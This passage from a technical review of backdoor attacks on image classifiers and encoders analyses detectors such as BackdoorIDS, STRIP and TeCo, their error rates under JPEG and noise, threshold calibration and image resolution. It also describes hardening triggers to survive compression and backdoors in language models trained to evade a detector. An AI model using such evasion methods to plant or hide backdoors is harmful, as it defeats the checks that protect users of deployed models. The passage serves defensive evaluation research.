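| Drupe | ResNet-34, GTSRB | 632 / 11,998 | 82.75% | 19.18% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,500 / 47,500 | 93.08% | 28.38% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP vision transformer, ImageNet | 2,500 / 47,500 | 95.84% | 25.76% |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5, COCO captions | 100 / 1,900 | 97.00% | 23.78% |

BackdoorIDS had a higher TPR in every row than the two rival detectors in the same test. One of them, DeDe, which tries to rebuild each picture from its embedding, caught only 7 of the 100 BadVision pictures. The rivals' false positive rates were about as high as BackdoorIDS's, between 18% and 32%.

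With false positive rates like these, most flags are wrong. If a share *p* of incoming pictures has a trigger, the share of flags that are correct is

*p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

In the test with the CLIP vision transformer, BackdoorIDS caught 2,396 of the 2,500 triggered pictures and flagged about 12,236 of the 47,500 clean ones, so 16% of its flags were right. Triggered pictures made up 5% of the test set, but they are probably much rarer in real traffic. If one picture in 1,000 had a trigger, about one flag in 270 would be right with the same error rates.

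A coarser grid reduces the problem. With 8 by 8 cells, the FPR on the same encoder fell to 6.67% and the TPR to 86.40%. If 5% of the pictures had triggers, about two in five flags would be correct, but the number of missed triggers would rise from 104 to 340. Raising *s* has a similar effect. Huang and colleagues found that it lowers the FPR steeply at first while reducing the TPR only slightly.

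The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does with a flagged image. Huang and colleagues count every flagged clean image as a classification error, and by that measure clean accuracy for the CLIP vision transformer fell from 61.39% to 46.92%. A system that purifies flagged images and then classifies them would lose less accuracy.

### The noise and JPEG tests

For the robustness test, Huang and colleagues used BadEncoder on 32-pixel house numbers and BadCLIP with the vision transformer on 224-pixel photographs.

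Huang and colleagues first added Gaussian noise of increasing strength. On the house numbers, false alarms rose slowly. The classifier's accuracy fell quickly at high noise even without the detector, so they attribute the false alarms to the classifier's growing difficulty with the images. On the photographs, noise made almost no difference to detection, which they attribute to the larger image size.

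They then compressed the pictures with JPEG at qualities from 100 down to 20. On the house numbers, BackdoorIDS performed about as well as before, except for a small loss of TPR at quality 20. On the photographs, detection was stable at higher qualities but failed completely below 40.

Huang and colleagues checked the first of these losses against the attack success rate (ASR). When a detector is in use, they count an attack as successful only if the picture passes the detector and the model then gives the answer the attacker wants. ASR would therefore have risen if BackdoorIDS had begun to miss working triggers at quality 20. It did not rise, so they conclude that the additional pictures BackdoorIDS missed had triggers that no longer worked.

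That is the most natural reading, although it is a little surprising because the trigger, a white square 10 pixels wide, should remain visible at quality 20 unless the background is also bright. An unchanged ASR could also result from two opposite changes, if compression disabled some triggers that the detector used to miss while the detector began to miss others that still worked. Results for each picture would rule this out.

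The breakdown on photographs is harder to judge. Huang and colleagues explain it by the fine detail that compression removes from high-resolution pictures, but their account does not mention whether the trigger still worked. Two explanations are possible:

- Compression disabled the trigger. BadCLIP's patch is an optimised pattern, and the optimised patch in Xue and colleagues' test lost almost half of its success at quality 50. If this is the explanation, the TPR should have fallen to about the FPR on equally compressed clean pictures, and not to zero.
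- The trigger still worked but dominated the embedding less. The first five embeddings would then lie further apart, and for CLIP the detector multiplies that distance by 50. If the average distance rose from 0.0005 to 0.01, the radius would rise from 0.025 to 0.5. A jump of 0.4 would then fit inside the radius, and the detector would find a single cluster.

The patch is 32 pixels wide and covers at least 16 JPEG blocks, so it may well have survived compression on many photographs. The ASR of the undefended encoder at qualities 20 to 40 would show whether it did. An ASR near the uncompressed value of 99.99% would mean that the detector failed, while one close to zero would mean that compression had left no working trigger to detect. Until someone reports this ASR, the paper's general conclusion that BackdoorIDS is robust to JPEG compression holds only for the small pictures, and for the photographs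 at quality 40 and above.

### Separating active triggers from inactive ones

In one test without any preprocessing, Huang and colleagues looked into why the detector's true positive rate on the Drupe attack was only 82.75%. They split the triggered images into those the detector caught and those it missed, and measured how often the attack worked in each group.

The detector caught 523 of the 632 triggered traffic signs, and 89.51% of those it caught (about 468) had an active trigger. Of the 109 it missed, 48.98% (about 53) had an active trigger.

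| | Flagged | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger active | 468 | 53 | 521 |
| Trigger inactive | 55 | 56 | 111 |
| All triggered pictures | 523 | 109 | 632 |

Among active triggers, the detection rate was 468 out of 521, or about 90%. More than half of the apparent misses were harmless.

By these counts, about 8.4% of triggered pictures (53 of 632) both passed the detector and activated the backdoor. Huang and colleagues report 7.59%, which corresponds to 48 pictures. No whole number of pictures out of 109 gives their figure of 48.98%, but 48 out of 98 does. They may therefore have left 11 of the missed pictures out of that percentage, perhaps because those signs already belonged to the target class. Their counts of clean pictures also give an FPR of 17.8%, not the reported 19.18%, and a clean accuracy after detection of about 64%, not 55.95%. These discrepancies do not change the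 conclusion about Drupe.

BackdoorIDS also flagged about half of the pictures with inactive triggers, compared with 18% of clean pictures. An inactive trigger may still move a picture's embedding part of the way towards the target without changing the final label. It is therefore unclear whether flagging such a picture is a success or a mistake, and a tester should report these flags separately.

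BadCLIP on the vision transformer did not follow Drupe's pattern. BackdoorIDS missed 4.16% of triggered pictures, and nearly all of those activated the backdoor (4.12% of all triggered pictures).

Tests of detectors for language models also differ in what they count as a backdoored input. *ConfGuard* (2025) counts an input only if the model's output contains the attacker's full target text. Other tests count every input with a trigger, which can make two very different results look the same. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares a language model's text with the predictions of a smaller model running beside it. Wen and colleagues trained backdoors to evade this detector. Against one with an ASR of 92%, the detector's AUROC was 0.557, so it was nearly useless against a working attack. Against another with an ASR of 1%, its AUROC was 0.535, but that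 backdoor produced almost no attacker-chosen output to detect. Wen and colleagues conclude that no attack in their experiments combined high success with low detectability, but the first result contradicts this.

### The test, step by step

The earlier procedure for measuring ASR produces two processed copies of each test image, one with the trigger and one without. A detector test can use the same files.

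1. Start both copies from the same file format and process them identically.
2. Run the undefended model on both. Count the trigger as active if the triggered copy gets the target answer and the clean copy does not.
3. Run the detector on the same files with its original threshold.
4. Report the share of active triggers it missed, the share of inactive triggers it flagged and the share of processed clean copies it flagged.
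5. Choose a new threshold using other clean pictures that have had the same processing, and repeat step 4.
6. Do all this at several strengths, including no processing.

The file format in step 1 matters because a detector may react to traces of earlier compression. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports an example from detectors of AI-generated pictures. When all pictures were resized to 512 pixels, JPEG compression appeared to improve one detector, raising its AUROC from 0.740 to 0.762. At the pictures' native size, compression lowered it from 0.735 to 0.693. The paper attributes the apparent improvement partly to a bias in the dataset's file formats. A backdoor test could have a similar bias if the clean pictures were already JPEGs and the triggered ones were newly saved in a lossless format.

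The share of all triggered pictures that are active and missed is also useful to report because it measures the remaining danger, but it cannot replace the miss rate among active triggers. Suppose a detector misses 10% of active triggers when ASR is 95%, so 9.5% of triggered pictures get through and work. After compression, ASR is 20% and the detector misses half of the active triggers, so 10% of triggered pictures get through and work. The danger has hardly changed, but the detector is now five times as likely to miss a working trigger.

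### The old threshold and a new one

Compression can shift all of a detector's scores, as in the earlier AUROC example, and choosing a new threshold fixes this. Compression can also give triggered and clean images similar scores, in which case no threshold will separate them well.

Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, measured both effects on a detector of AI-generated chest X-rays. They set its threshold on 3,000 real, uncompressed X-rays to give a 5% false-alarm rate. They then processed 1,000 real and 1,000 generated X-rays and compared the original threshold with one set on real X-rays processed the same way.

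| Processing | Threshold | Generated X-rays flagged | Real X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality 75 | Old | 98.7% | 82.0% |
| JPEG quality 75 | New | 48.6% | 6.5% |
| Shrinking to 128 pixels and enlarging again | Old | 97.8% | 80.7% |
| Shrinking to 128 pixels and enlarging again | New | 59.5% | 11.7% |

Under the old threshold, the detector flagged almost every X-ray after JPEG compression, so the detection rate alone did not reveal the harm. The new threshold removed most of the false alarms, but the detector found fewer than half of the generated X-rays at quality 75. Compression had also made it worse at ranking generated X-rays above real ones, reducing AUROC from 0.987 to 0.841. Training the detector on processed X-rays recovered part of this loss. It raised the detection rate by about 15 points, averaged over 13 kinds of processing.

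Compression can also lower a detector's scores. Cannas and colleagues tested a detector of generated images on a set based on ImageNet. Saving the images as JPEGs at quality 65 raised its misses from 53% to 79% and lowered its false alarms from 7% to 1%. AUROC stayed at 0.88, meaning the detector ranked the images as well overall as before, so a lower threshold should recover much of the lost detection.

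A simple rule for setting the threshold appears in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting adversarial examples. Take *n* clean pictures, score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a false positive rate of at most α, the threshold is the score at position

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and the detector flags a new picture only if its score is higher. With 999 clean pictures and an α of 5%, *k* is 950. With fewer than 19 pictures, *k* is larger than *n*, so no threshold can guarantee 5% and the rule flags nothing.

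The guarantee is an average over possible sets of calibration pictures, and it holds only if the new clean pictures resemble the calibration pictures. The paper therefore calls for new clean data whenever the preprocessing changes. Even a matched threshold needs checking on other pictures, since Shahriyar and colleagues aimed for 5% but got 11.7%. The calibration and test pictures should also come from separate sources. *IDEA* (2026), which tests a backdoor detector for AI agents that operate apps, uses different apps for the two sets.

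BackdoorIDS has no adjustable threshold on a score, but *s* can serve the same purpose. For each processed clean picture, a tester can find the smallest *s* at which its embeddings form a single cluster. This value is a suspicion score, because pictures with larger jumps need a larger *s*. The rule above then gives a value of *s* for the chosen false positive rate. This requires a set of clean pictures, which BackdoorIDS does not otherwise need.

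The next table shows how to read the combined results, using invented figures for a detector that catches 90% of active triggers on uncompressed images with a 5% false alarm rate.

| Result after compression | ASR without detector | Active triggers caught, old threshold | Clean pictures flagged, old threshold | Active triggers caught, new threshold at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers disabled | 10% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
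| Scores moved down | 90% | 45% | 1% | 88% |
| Evidence lost | 90% | 95% | 60% | 40% |

In the first row, the detector works as well as before, although its ordinary TPR would be only about 14% if the detector flagged images with inactive triggers as rarely as clean images. In the last row, the detection rate has risen, but the detector has lost most of its usefulness.

An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the scores still separate the two groups, but in reverse. When the smaller model in Wen and colleagues' test had the same backdoor as the main one, AUROC fell to 0.085 in one case, and reversing the score gave 0.915. A tester who sees such a value after compression should check whether the scores are reversed before concluding that the signal is gone.

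### How many pictures are enough

BackdoorIDS's highest detection rate, 97% for BadVision, comes from only 100 triggered pictures. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, shows how much this matters. If *q* is the measured rate and *n* the number of pictures, the ends of the 95% interval are

( *q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ), with *z* = 1.96

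The interval for 97 out of 100 is about 92% to 99%, so the true rate could be lower than the 95.84% for the CLIP vision transformer. The interval for CLIP is narrower, about 95% to 97%, because it is based on 2,500 pictures.

Splitting the pictures by whether the trigger is active makes the samples smaller, especially under heavy compression. In the first row of the invented table, an ASR of 10% on 900 triggered pictures leaves 90 active triggers. If the detector catches 81 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 82% to 95%. A tester would need 5,000 triggered pictures to get 500 active triggers at that ASR.

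False positive rates need intervals as well. *IDEA* reports these intervals for every detector and accepts a detector as correctly calibrated if the interval includes the target rate or lies entirely below it. To compare results before and after compression, the tester should use the same images and count how many changed from caught to missed and from missed to caught. This removes variation caused by some images being harder than others.

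BackdoorIDS also masks cells in random order, but this adds little uncertainty. Over ten random orders, the true positive rate for the CLIP vision transformer ranged from 95.04% to 96.48%. None of these intervals accounts for differences between separately trained models.

### When the detector also damages the picture

BackdoorIDS, STRIP and TeCo all add their own damage to any that a website's compression has already done to the picture. As in the earlier TeCo example, this can cause misses even when the trigger is still active. With STRIP, a trigger weakened by compression may still work on the picture alone but fail under the overlays, so the model's answers vary as they would for a clean picture. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) found that attackers could largely evade STRIP by making an attack only moderately strong, and compression may have the same effect unintentionally.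 *STEP* gives related evidence from audio, where STRIP's AUROC was at least 0.9997 for two triggers that withstood its overlays but about 0.76 for two that did not.

Noise already in an image also makes a detector's noise tests more severe than intended, especially the mild ones. The standard deviations of independent noise combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If an image already has noise of σ = 10 grey levels, adding σ = 5 gives a total of 11.2, more than twice the intended level, while adding σ = 20 gives 22.4, only slightly more than intended. A trigger that fails between 5 and 10 grey levels will have failed before the detector adds any noise. A clean image that is hard to classify may also change its label at a lower setting, which can increase false alarms.

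Repeated JPEG compression behaves differently, because the second round may change almost nothing. At quality 90, the highest-frequency luminance coefficient has a step of 20, so a value of 26 is rounded to 20. If the detector compresses the picture again at quality 90 on the same block grid, the value stays at 20. Apart from small pixel-rounding errors, the picture does not change, so the model's answer should not change either. A detector that relies on JPEG to disable a trigger would therefore find no change in the answer unless it compressed the picture more heavily than the website had. If the website or the operator cropped or resized the picture between the two rounds, the blocks would no longer line up and the second round would degrade the picture further.

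Direct tests of these effects are hard to find. Experiments with STRIP and TeCo on ImageNet or CelebA used images that were originally JPEGs, but the researchers added the triggers afterwards, so the triggers were never compressed. Huang and colleagues' JPEG test is the nearest published case, since masking is also a form of damage, but it does not explain the breakdown on photographs.

A tester can separate the two sources of damage by running the model on three versions of each picture: one processed by the website, one damaged by the detector, and one processed by the website and then damaged by the detector. If the trigger works after either step alone but fails after both, the attack succeeds on the live service, where the model receives the website's copy, but the detector reacts differently than it did in its designers' tests. The detector then needs milder damage or a new threshold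 for pictures from that website, and the tester should set the damage level and threshold using clean pictures that have passed through the same website.

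## Separating the effect of input resolution

Huang and colleagues attribute the results of their noise and JPEG tests partly to image size. They think the 224-pixel photographs withstood noise better than the 32-pixel house numbers because of spatial redundancy (neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information), but suffered more from JPEG because they had more fine detail to lose. If both explanations are right, larger images make detection more robust to noise but less robust to JPEG compression.

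### Redundancy and lost detail

The explanation for noise is consistent with the arithmetic. A 224×224 image has 49 pixels for every pixel in a 32×32 image of the same scene. Averaging 49 independent noise values divides their standard deviation by 7, so noise of σ = 21 grey levels harms the coarse content of the larger image about as much as σ = 3 harms the smaller one.

The explanation for JPEG fits less well. At a given quality factor, JPEG uses the same 8 by 8 blocks and the same quantisation steps whatever the size of the picture. Suppose a scene has 32 vertical stripes, alternately lighter and darker than mid-grey by *a*. In the 32-pixel picture each stripe is one pixel wide, and JPEG at quality 50 erases the pattern unless *a* is about 4 grey levels or more. In the 224-pixel picture each stripe is seven pixels wide. Most of the pattern falls into the lowest-frequency coefficients,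 which have small quantisation steps, so it survives when *a* is about 1 grey level or more.

The large picture also loses detail that is too fine for the small picture to show. The CLIP encoder may rely on that detail, in which case losing it would affect the embeddings that BackdoorIDS compares. But the JPEG calculation gives no reason to expect a solid or coarse trigger to be more fragile in a large picture.

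Size was also far from the only difference between the two cases:

| | Small pictures | Large pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | House numbers, 10 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
| Encoder | ResNet-18 | CLIP vision transformer |
| Trigger | Plain white square, bottom right | Optimised patch, centre |
| Trigger size | 10 by 10 pixels | 32 by 32 pixels |
| Share of the picture | 9.8% | 2.0% |
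| BackdoorIDS scaling factor *s* | 5 | 50 |
| Masking cell | 2 by 2 pixels | 14 by 14 pixels |

Any of these could have contributed to the collapse below quality 40. The white square is flat, so low-frequency coefficients encode most of it, while the optimised patch may depend on texture. This transformer also divides a 224-pixel picture into 49 squares, and the patch fills exactly one of them. A different encoder might respond differently to compression of that square. Huang and colleagues list the ImageNet pictures as 256 pixels wide and do not state whether they compressed them before or after reducing them to 224.

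Huang and colleagues could partly check this with little extra work, because they also tested a CLIP encoder with a ResNet-50 design on the same photographs with the same type of trigger. If BackdoorIDS also failed below quality 40 on that encoder, the transformer could not be the sole cause, and if it did not fail, picture size alone could not explain the collapse.

### Three triggers at 32 and 224 pixels

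Xue and colleagues ran their compression test on CIFAR-10 and on face images 224 pixels wide. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) at both sizes for models trained only on uncompressed triggers, with the same compression settings as before.

| Trigger | JPEG, 32 → 224 pixels | JPEG2000, 32 → 224 pixels | WebP, 32 → 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise pattern | 6.63% → 11.45% | 6.20% → 14.60% | 3.97% → 12.85% |
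| "TEST" logo | 85.58% → 96.05% | 86.29% → 95.25% | 86.79% → 95.05% |
| Optimised patch | 54.73% → 96.55% | 79.78% → 96.40% | 75.38% → 96.30% |

All three triggers worked better on the larger pictures, whereas Huang and colleagues' explanation for JPEG suggests they should have done worse. The optimised patch improved most, and the choice of format no longer made much difference to it.

The gains probably differed so much because the patterns' smallest details differ in size, measured in pixels. A logo that grows with the picture has wider strokes, and an enlarged patch has coarser features, so JPEG preserves more of both. Random noise changes from one pixel to the next at either size, and JPEG removes most of it from each block of a smooth cheek or forehead. A 224-pixel picture has 784 luminance blocks, compared with 16 in a 32-pixel picture, but the extra blocks help little if JPEG erases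 the pattern in nearly all of them.

This comparison is also confounded. Xue and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with ten classes for the small images and a VGG-16 with 100 classes for the large ones. They poisoned 8% of the CIFAR-10 training images (4,000) but 4% of the face images (400). They do not give the size of the logo or the patch in pixels, so the explanation based on grain relies on the assumption that both covered more pixels in the larger images.

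The number of classes also affects what a low ASR means. On CIFAR-10, ordinary mistakes could account for an ASR of 6.63%. The face classifier was right on about 96% of clean, uncompressed pictures, and its mistakes could fall on any of 99 wrong labels, so an ASR of 11.45% is more likely to include a real remaining effect. The larger pictures may therefore have helped the noise trigger more than the 5-point difference suggests.

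In one case, ASR was instead higher on the small pictures. When Xue and colleagues included compressed triggers in training, the noise trigger's ASR after JPEG was 98.77% on the small pictures and 81.75% on the large ones. After JPEG2000 and WebP, it was about 98% at both sizes. The smaller number of poisoned faces may have contributed to the gap under JPEG, but it does not explain why there was no gap under the other two formats.

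### How the signal grows with the picture

The earlier formula for noise isolates the effect of resolution more cleanly, because it involves no dataset or model. A pattern that changes *n* pixels by *a* grey levels has a best possible signal-to-noise ratio of *a*√*n*/σ. If the pattern covers the whole picture, going from 32 to 224 pixels a side multiplies √*n*, and therefore the ratio, by seven. With *a* = 2 and σ = 20, the ratio rises from 3.2 to 22.4.

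For a patch, the answer depends on whether the patch grows with the picture. If the white square from the earlier example stays 3 by 3 pixels, its ratio is about 19 in a picture of any size. If it keeps its share of the picture, it becomes 21 by 21 pixels and its ratio rises to about 133.

Researchers have followed both rules and several in between. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) describes BadNets patches of 3 by 3 pixels on CIFAR-10, 6 by 6 on Tiny ImageNet and 21 by 21 on larger photographs, with sizes chosen so that the attack would work. *Sleeper Agent* (2021), which introduced the clean-label attack of that name, used a patch that had more pixels on larger images but covered a smaller share of them, like Huang and colleagues' triggers.

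| Trigger | At 32 pixels | At 224 pixels | Share of the picture | Change in ratio at equal amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size in pixels | 3 by 3 | 3 by 3 | 0.88% → 0.02% | none |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 by 10 | 32 by 32 | 9.8% → 2.0% | 3.2 times |
| *Sleeper Agent* | 8 by 8 | 30 by 30 | 6.25% → 1.79% | 3.75 times |
| Fixed share | 3 by 3 | 21 by 21 | 0.88% → 0.88% | 7 times |
| Whole picture | 32 by 32 | 224 by 224 | 100% → 100% | 7 times |

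Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*, derived a similar rule for a faint random pattern spread over most of the picture. They considered a single artificial neuron whose weights match the pattern, and treated the picture's own pixel values as independent random numbers. The neuron recognises the trigger with probability

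1 − Q( (*m*/2) · √(*M*/*C*) )

where *m* is the amplitude, *M* is the number of pixel values that the pattern changes (three per pixel in a colour picture), *C* is the average squared pixel value, and Q(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. This is the earlier ratio with the picture in the role of the noise: √*C* is about 147 grey levels if pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 255. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger pictures are more vulnerable because an attacker can use a fainter trigger.

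Their experiments do not show this clearly. For a success rate of 99.9%, they calculate a minimum amplitude of 2.94 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 0.12 on Belgian traffic signs 224 pixels wide. An ordinary image file could not store a uniform change of 0.12, because pixel values are whole numbers, and the experiments used default amplitudes of 4 and 3. Results at equal amplitudes are more useful. At 2 grey levels, the attack success rate was 91.34% on CIFAR-10 and 90.74% on the traffic signs. At 3, it was 92.08% and 98.58%.

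The formula also predicts that the ASR rises steeply with amplitude, but on CIFAR-10 it rose only from 92.48% at 1 grey level to 96.49% at 6. Neighbouring pixels in real pictures resemble each other, so a network can separate a faint pattern from the scene far better than the single neuron does. Something other than signal strength probably limited the attack. The traffic-sign model was also trained on far fewer poisoned pictures, 228 compared with 2,500, and its pattern used squares 14 pixels wide instead of 4.

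A network may also need a patch of some minimum size in pixels. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) kept the images at 224 by 224 pixels and varied only the patch size, with eight models for each size. A 2 by 2 patch did not work, a 4 by 4 patch began to work, and success rose up to 16 by 16 and then levelled off. Under the formula, the ratio should double again between 16 and 32 pixels, but success at 32 may have fallen slightly. A 4 by 4 patch is only 0.03% of the image, so a trigger can work even when it covers a tiny share of the image.

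### The same question for detectors

A frequency detector can miss a trigger in a large image even when the trigger still works on the backdoored model. Liu and colleagues compared TeCo with Zeng and colleagues' frequency detector on images of three sizes. The AUROCs below are averages over the two classifiers they trained on each dataset.

| Dataset | Width in pixels | Frequency detector, BadNets | Frequency detector, blended | Frequency detector, SSBA | TeCo, BadNets |
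|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 0.989 | 0.966 | 0.896 | 0.797 |
| GTSRB | 32 | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.544 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 0.979 | 0.961 | 0.889 | 0.922 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 | 0.700 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| ImageNet200 | 224 | 0.526 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.976 |

For BadNets, the frequency detector went from nearly perfect to nearly useless as the pictures grew, but it stayed excellent for the blended trigger.

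A likely reason is that a larger picture dilutes the patch's signal. The detector applies the DCT to the whole picture, so a 224-pixel picture has 49 times as many coefficients as a 32-pixel one. A patch of fixed size and brightness has the same total energy (the sum of its squared pixel changes) in either picture, so its average strength per coefficient is only a seventh as large in the larger one, while the picture's own content in each coefficient stays roughly the same. The blended trigger covers every pixel, so its energy grows with the picture and its strength per coefficient does not fall.

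A patch that covers a fixed share of the image would weaken less as resolution increases. Its fine detail comes mainly from its edges, whose length grows with the image's width, while the number of coefficients grows with the width squared. From 32 to 224 pixels, the average strength of the fine coefficients would fall by a factor of about 2.6 instead of 7.

TeCo moved in the opposite direction on the same attack. Part of its improvement comes from more effective triggers. BadNets had an ASR of 88% to 96% on the 32-pixel datasets and above 99.7% on the others, and TeCo cannot detect a trigger that does not work. This difference in ASR accounts for at most about 0.06 of the AUROC improvement. The classifiers also differed, since Liu and colleagues used much larger, pretrained networks for ImageNet200.

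The choice of dataset alone can affect detection as much as image size does. CIFAR-10 and GTSRB images have the same width, but the frequency detector's AUROC for SSBA was 0.896 on one and 0.544 on the other.

Zeng and colleagues found that triggers are easier to detect in larger pictures. They resized one dataset, the PubFig faces, to ten widths from 32 to 224 pixels and tried to separate clean from triggered pictures with a linear classifier. Its performance became satisfactory above about 160 pixels. They reason that a larger picture has more high-frequency coefficients, which record a trigger's traces in more detail.

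This is the better-controlled comparison, because the dataset stayed the same. But the larger images also increased the linear classifier's inputs from 3,072 to 150,528, giving it more freedom to fit the data. Zeng and colleagues do not state whether the patch grew too. If they enlarged small face crops, the clean images would have had little fine detail, and a sharp-edged patch would have stood out more.

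Their detector caught nearly all BadNets images at a width of 224 pixels but did barely better than chance in Liu and colleagues' test at the same width, so width cannot explain the difference. Patch size, image content and the detector's training are more likely explanations.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Any two of picture width, trigger width and the trigger's share of the picture determine the third. The effect of resolution therefore depends on whether the patch keeps a fixed pixel size or a fixed share, and an experiment should measure both cases.

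Abad and colleagues took a step towards this by setting the patch at 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 128 pixels and Tiny ImageNet images to 224, but did not test one dataset at several sizes. Their results show that a test must tightly control the patch's size and position. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10, widening the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width, or from about 8 to 10 pixels, raised ASR from 40% to over 90%. On Tiny ImageNet, most patches in the corners failed, while those in the middle worked.

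A suitable design starts with photographs at least 256 pixels wide, from about ten classes, and shrinks them to four widths. Shrinking is better than enlarging small pictures because enlarging adds pixels without adding detail. The table gives the patch's width as a share of the picture's width.

| Picture width | 8-pixel patch | 16-pixel patch | 32-pixel patch | 64-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
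| 32 | 25% | – | – | – |
| 64 | 12.5% | 25% | – | – |
| 128 | 6.25% | 12.5% | 25% | – |
| 256 | 3.1% | 6.25% | 12.5% | 25% |

The patch's size in pixels is the same down each column, and the picture's size is the same across each row. The patch's share of the picture is the same along a diagonal from top left to bottom right.

1. Use one model family that accepts any input width, such as a ResNet, and train it from scratch at each width. Keep the classes, the number of poisoned pictures and the training schedule the same.
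2. Use a plain white patch and a textured one. Make the textured patch in two versions, one whose squares stay 2 pixels wide and one whose squares grow with the patch. Add a faint pattern with 2-pixel squares that covers the whole picture.
3. Keep each patch in the same relative position and aligned with the JPEG blocks. Repeat a few cases with the patch shifted by 4 pixels.
4. Train three models with different random seeds for each combination, and three clean models at each width. The two versions of the textured patch are identical at 8 pixels, so this takes 102 training runs.
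5. Follow the earlier procedure for measuring ASR, with JPEG and noise applied separately at several strengths.
6. To test the order of operations, put the trigger on the 256-pixel picture and scale it so that it has the intended size after shrinking. Compress one copy before shrinking it and another copy afterwards, at the same quality.
7. Run the earlier detector test on the same files. Train the frequency detector and set every threshold separately at each width.

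The same quality factor or σ usually harms a small picture more than a large one, so the tester should also compare ASR at equal losses of clean accuracy. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a median filter 3 pixels wide, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, cut clean accuracy from 87.1% to 22.1% on CIFAR-10 but only from 91.8% to 80.8% on the 224-pixel traffic signs. Filters of other widths did not follow this pattern, and one 5 pixels wide reduced accuracy on the traffic signs to 2.4%.

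If ASR after JPEG stays level down each column and rises along the diagonals, the trigger's size in pixels protects it from compression. If ASR decreases down the columns even without processing, the network is failing to detect small patches in large images, and compression is not the cause. If enlarging a textured patch helps it survive JPEG only when its squares are enlarged too, that would confirm that grain explains Xue and colleagues' results.

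If dilution explains the frequency detector's failure on ImageNet200, its AUROC for the white patch should fall steeply down the columns and less steeply along the diagonals, while its AUROC for the whole-picture pattern should not fall. If AUROC instead rises with width in both directions, as Zeng and colleagues' reasoning suggests, the failure must have another cause.

Compressing before shrinking should do much less damage than compressing afterwards, because shrinking averages away most of the rounding errors.

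## Testing with triggers designed to survive the processing

Most attackers in the tests so far prepared their triggers for images that reach the model unchanged. A defence may stop those triggers only because they are fragile. If an attacker expects compression and chooses a sturdier pattern, or trains the model to respond to what remains of a fragile one after compression, the same defence may have no effect. ShrinkPad, for example, disabled most BadNets triggers but barely affected a model trained on moved and resized triggers.

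An adaptive test assumes an attacker who knows the preprocessing or the detector. One working trigger proves that the defence can fail, but a trigger may fail only because the tester did not try hard enough.

### Models that have also learned compressed triggers

Random noise was the most fragile of the three triggers that Xue and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. A defender who tested only that trigger might adopt JPEG compression at quality 50 as a nearly complete defence that takes little compute.

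Xue and colleagues then trained "hardened" models on the same triggers. They compressed 3,000 of the 4,000 poisoned pictures, using JPEG, JPEG2000 and WebP, and trained the models to represent a triggered picture the same way before and after compression.

| Trigger | ASR after JPEG, ordinary model | ASR after JPEG, hardened model | Clean accuracy, ordinary → hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise pattern | 6.63% | 98.77% | 84.35% → 83.41% |
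| "TEST" logo | 85.58% | 99.39% | 84.34% → 83.98% |
| Optimised patch | 54.73% | 99.68% | 84.66% → 83.79% |

Compression had almost no effect on the hardened models. Their clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, so an owner who checks only accuracy would not notice the difference. The attack also worked with fewer compressed pictures. With 300 in the training set, the noise trigger's ASR after JPEG compression was 74.98%, and with 600 it was 95.02%.

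The hardened models may have learned that any compressed picture is a dog, with or without the noise pattern, as can happen in attacks that use JPEG traces as poison. All 3,000 compressed training pictures had the label "dog", while the clean training pictures were apparently all uncompressed. Xue and colleagues measured clean accuracy only on uncompressed pictures, so their results cannot rule this out. However, ASR fell at low JPEG qualities, where compression leaves the strongest traces, so the models probably still needed part of the pattern.

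If a defender compresses every input and compression alone activates the backdoor, the model will also label clean pictures "dog", and the defender will soon notice. A backdoor that also requires the noise pattern stays hidden.

### Formats the attacker did not prepare for

Xue and colleagues also hardened a model against JPEG alone. On CIFAR-10, the noise trigger's ASR was then 67.9% after JPEG2000 and 72.4% after WebP, compared with less than 7% for the ordinary model. The results on faces were similar, at 66.3% and 68.8%. Most, but not all, of the protection therefore carried over to formats not used in the hardening.

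A defender gains little by keeping secret which of these formats they use, because training on all three raised ASR on CIFAR-10 to at least 97.69% after each one. By contrast, the FTrojan trigger that Li and colleagues had made to survive only one codec mostly failed after an additional JPEG step.

### A coarser pattern

An attacker who cannot control training can change the trigger instead. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a clean-label attack whose trigger is the one-pixel checkerboard from the earlier calculations. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so a pattern that alternates at every pixel stands out and a network learns it easily. With an amplitude of 10 grey levels and 20 poisoned pictures among CIFAR-10's 50,000, ASR was 95.72%. A clean model gave the target label to about 5% of the same triggered pictures.

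This pattern's fine detail makes it easy to learn but also easy to remove, so Yang and colleagues compared it with a two-pixel checkerboard under several kinds of filtering. The table gives ASR on CIFAR-10. "Normal" means the trigger was as strong in the test pictures as in the training pictures, and "double" means it was twice as strong.

| Processing | Fine, normal | Fine, double | Coarse, normal | Coarse, double |
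|---|---|---|---|---|
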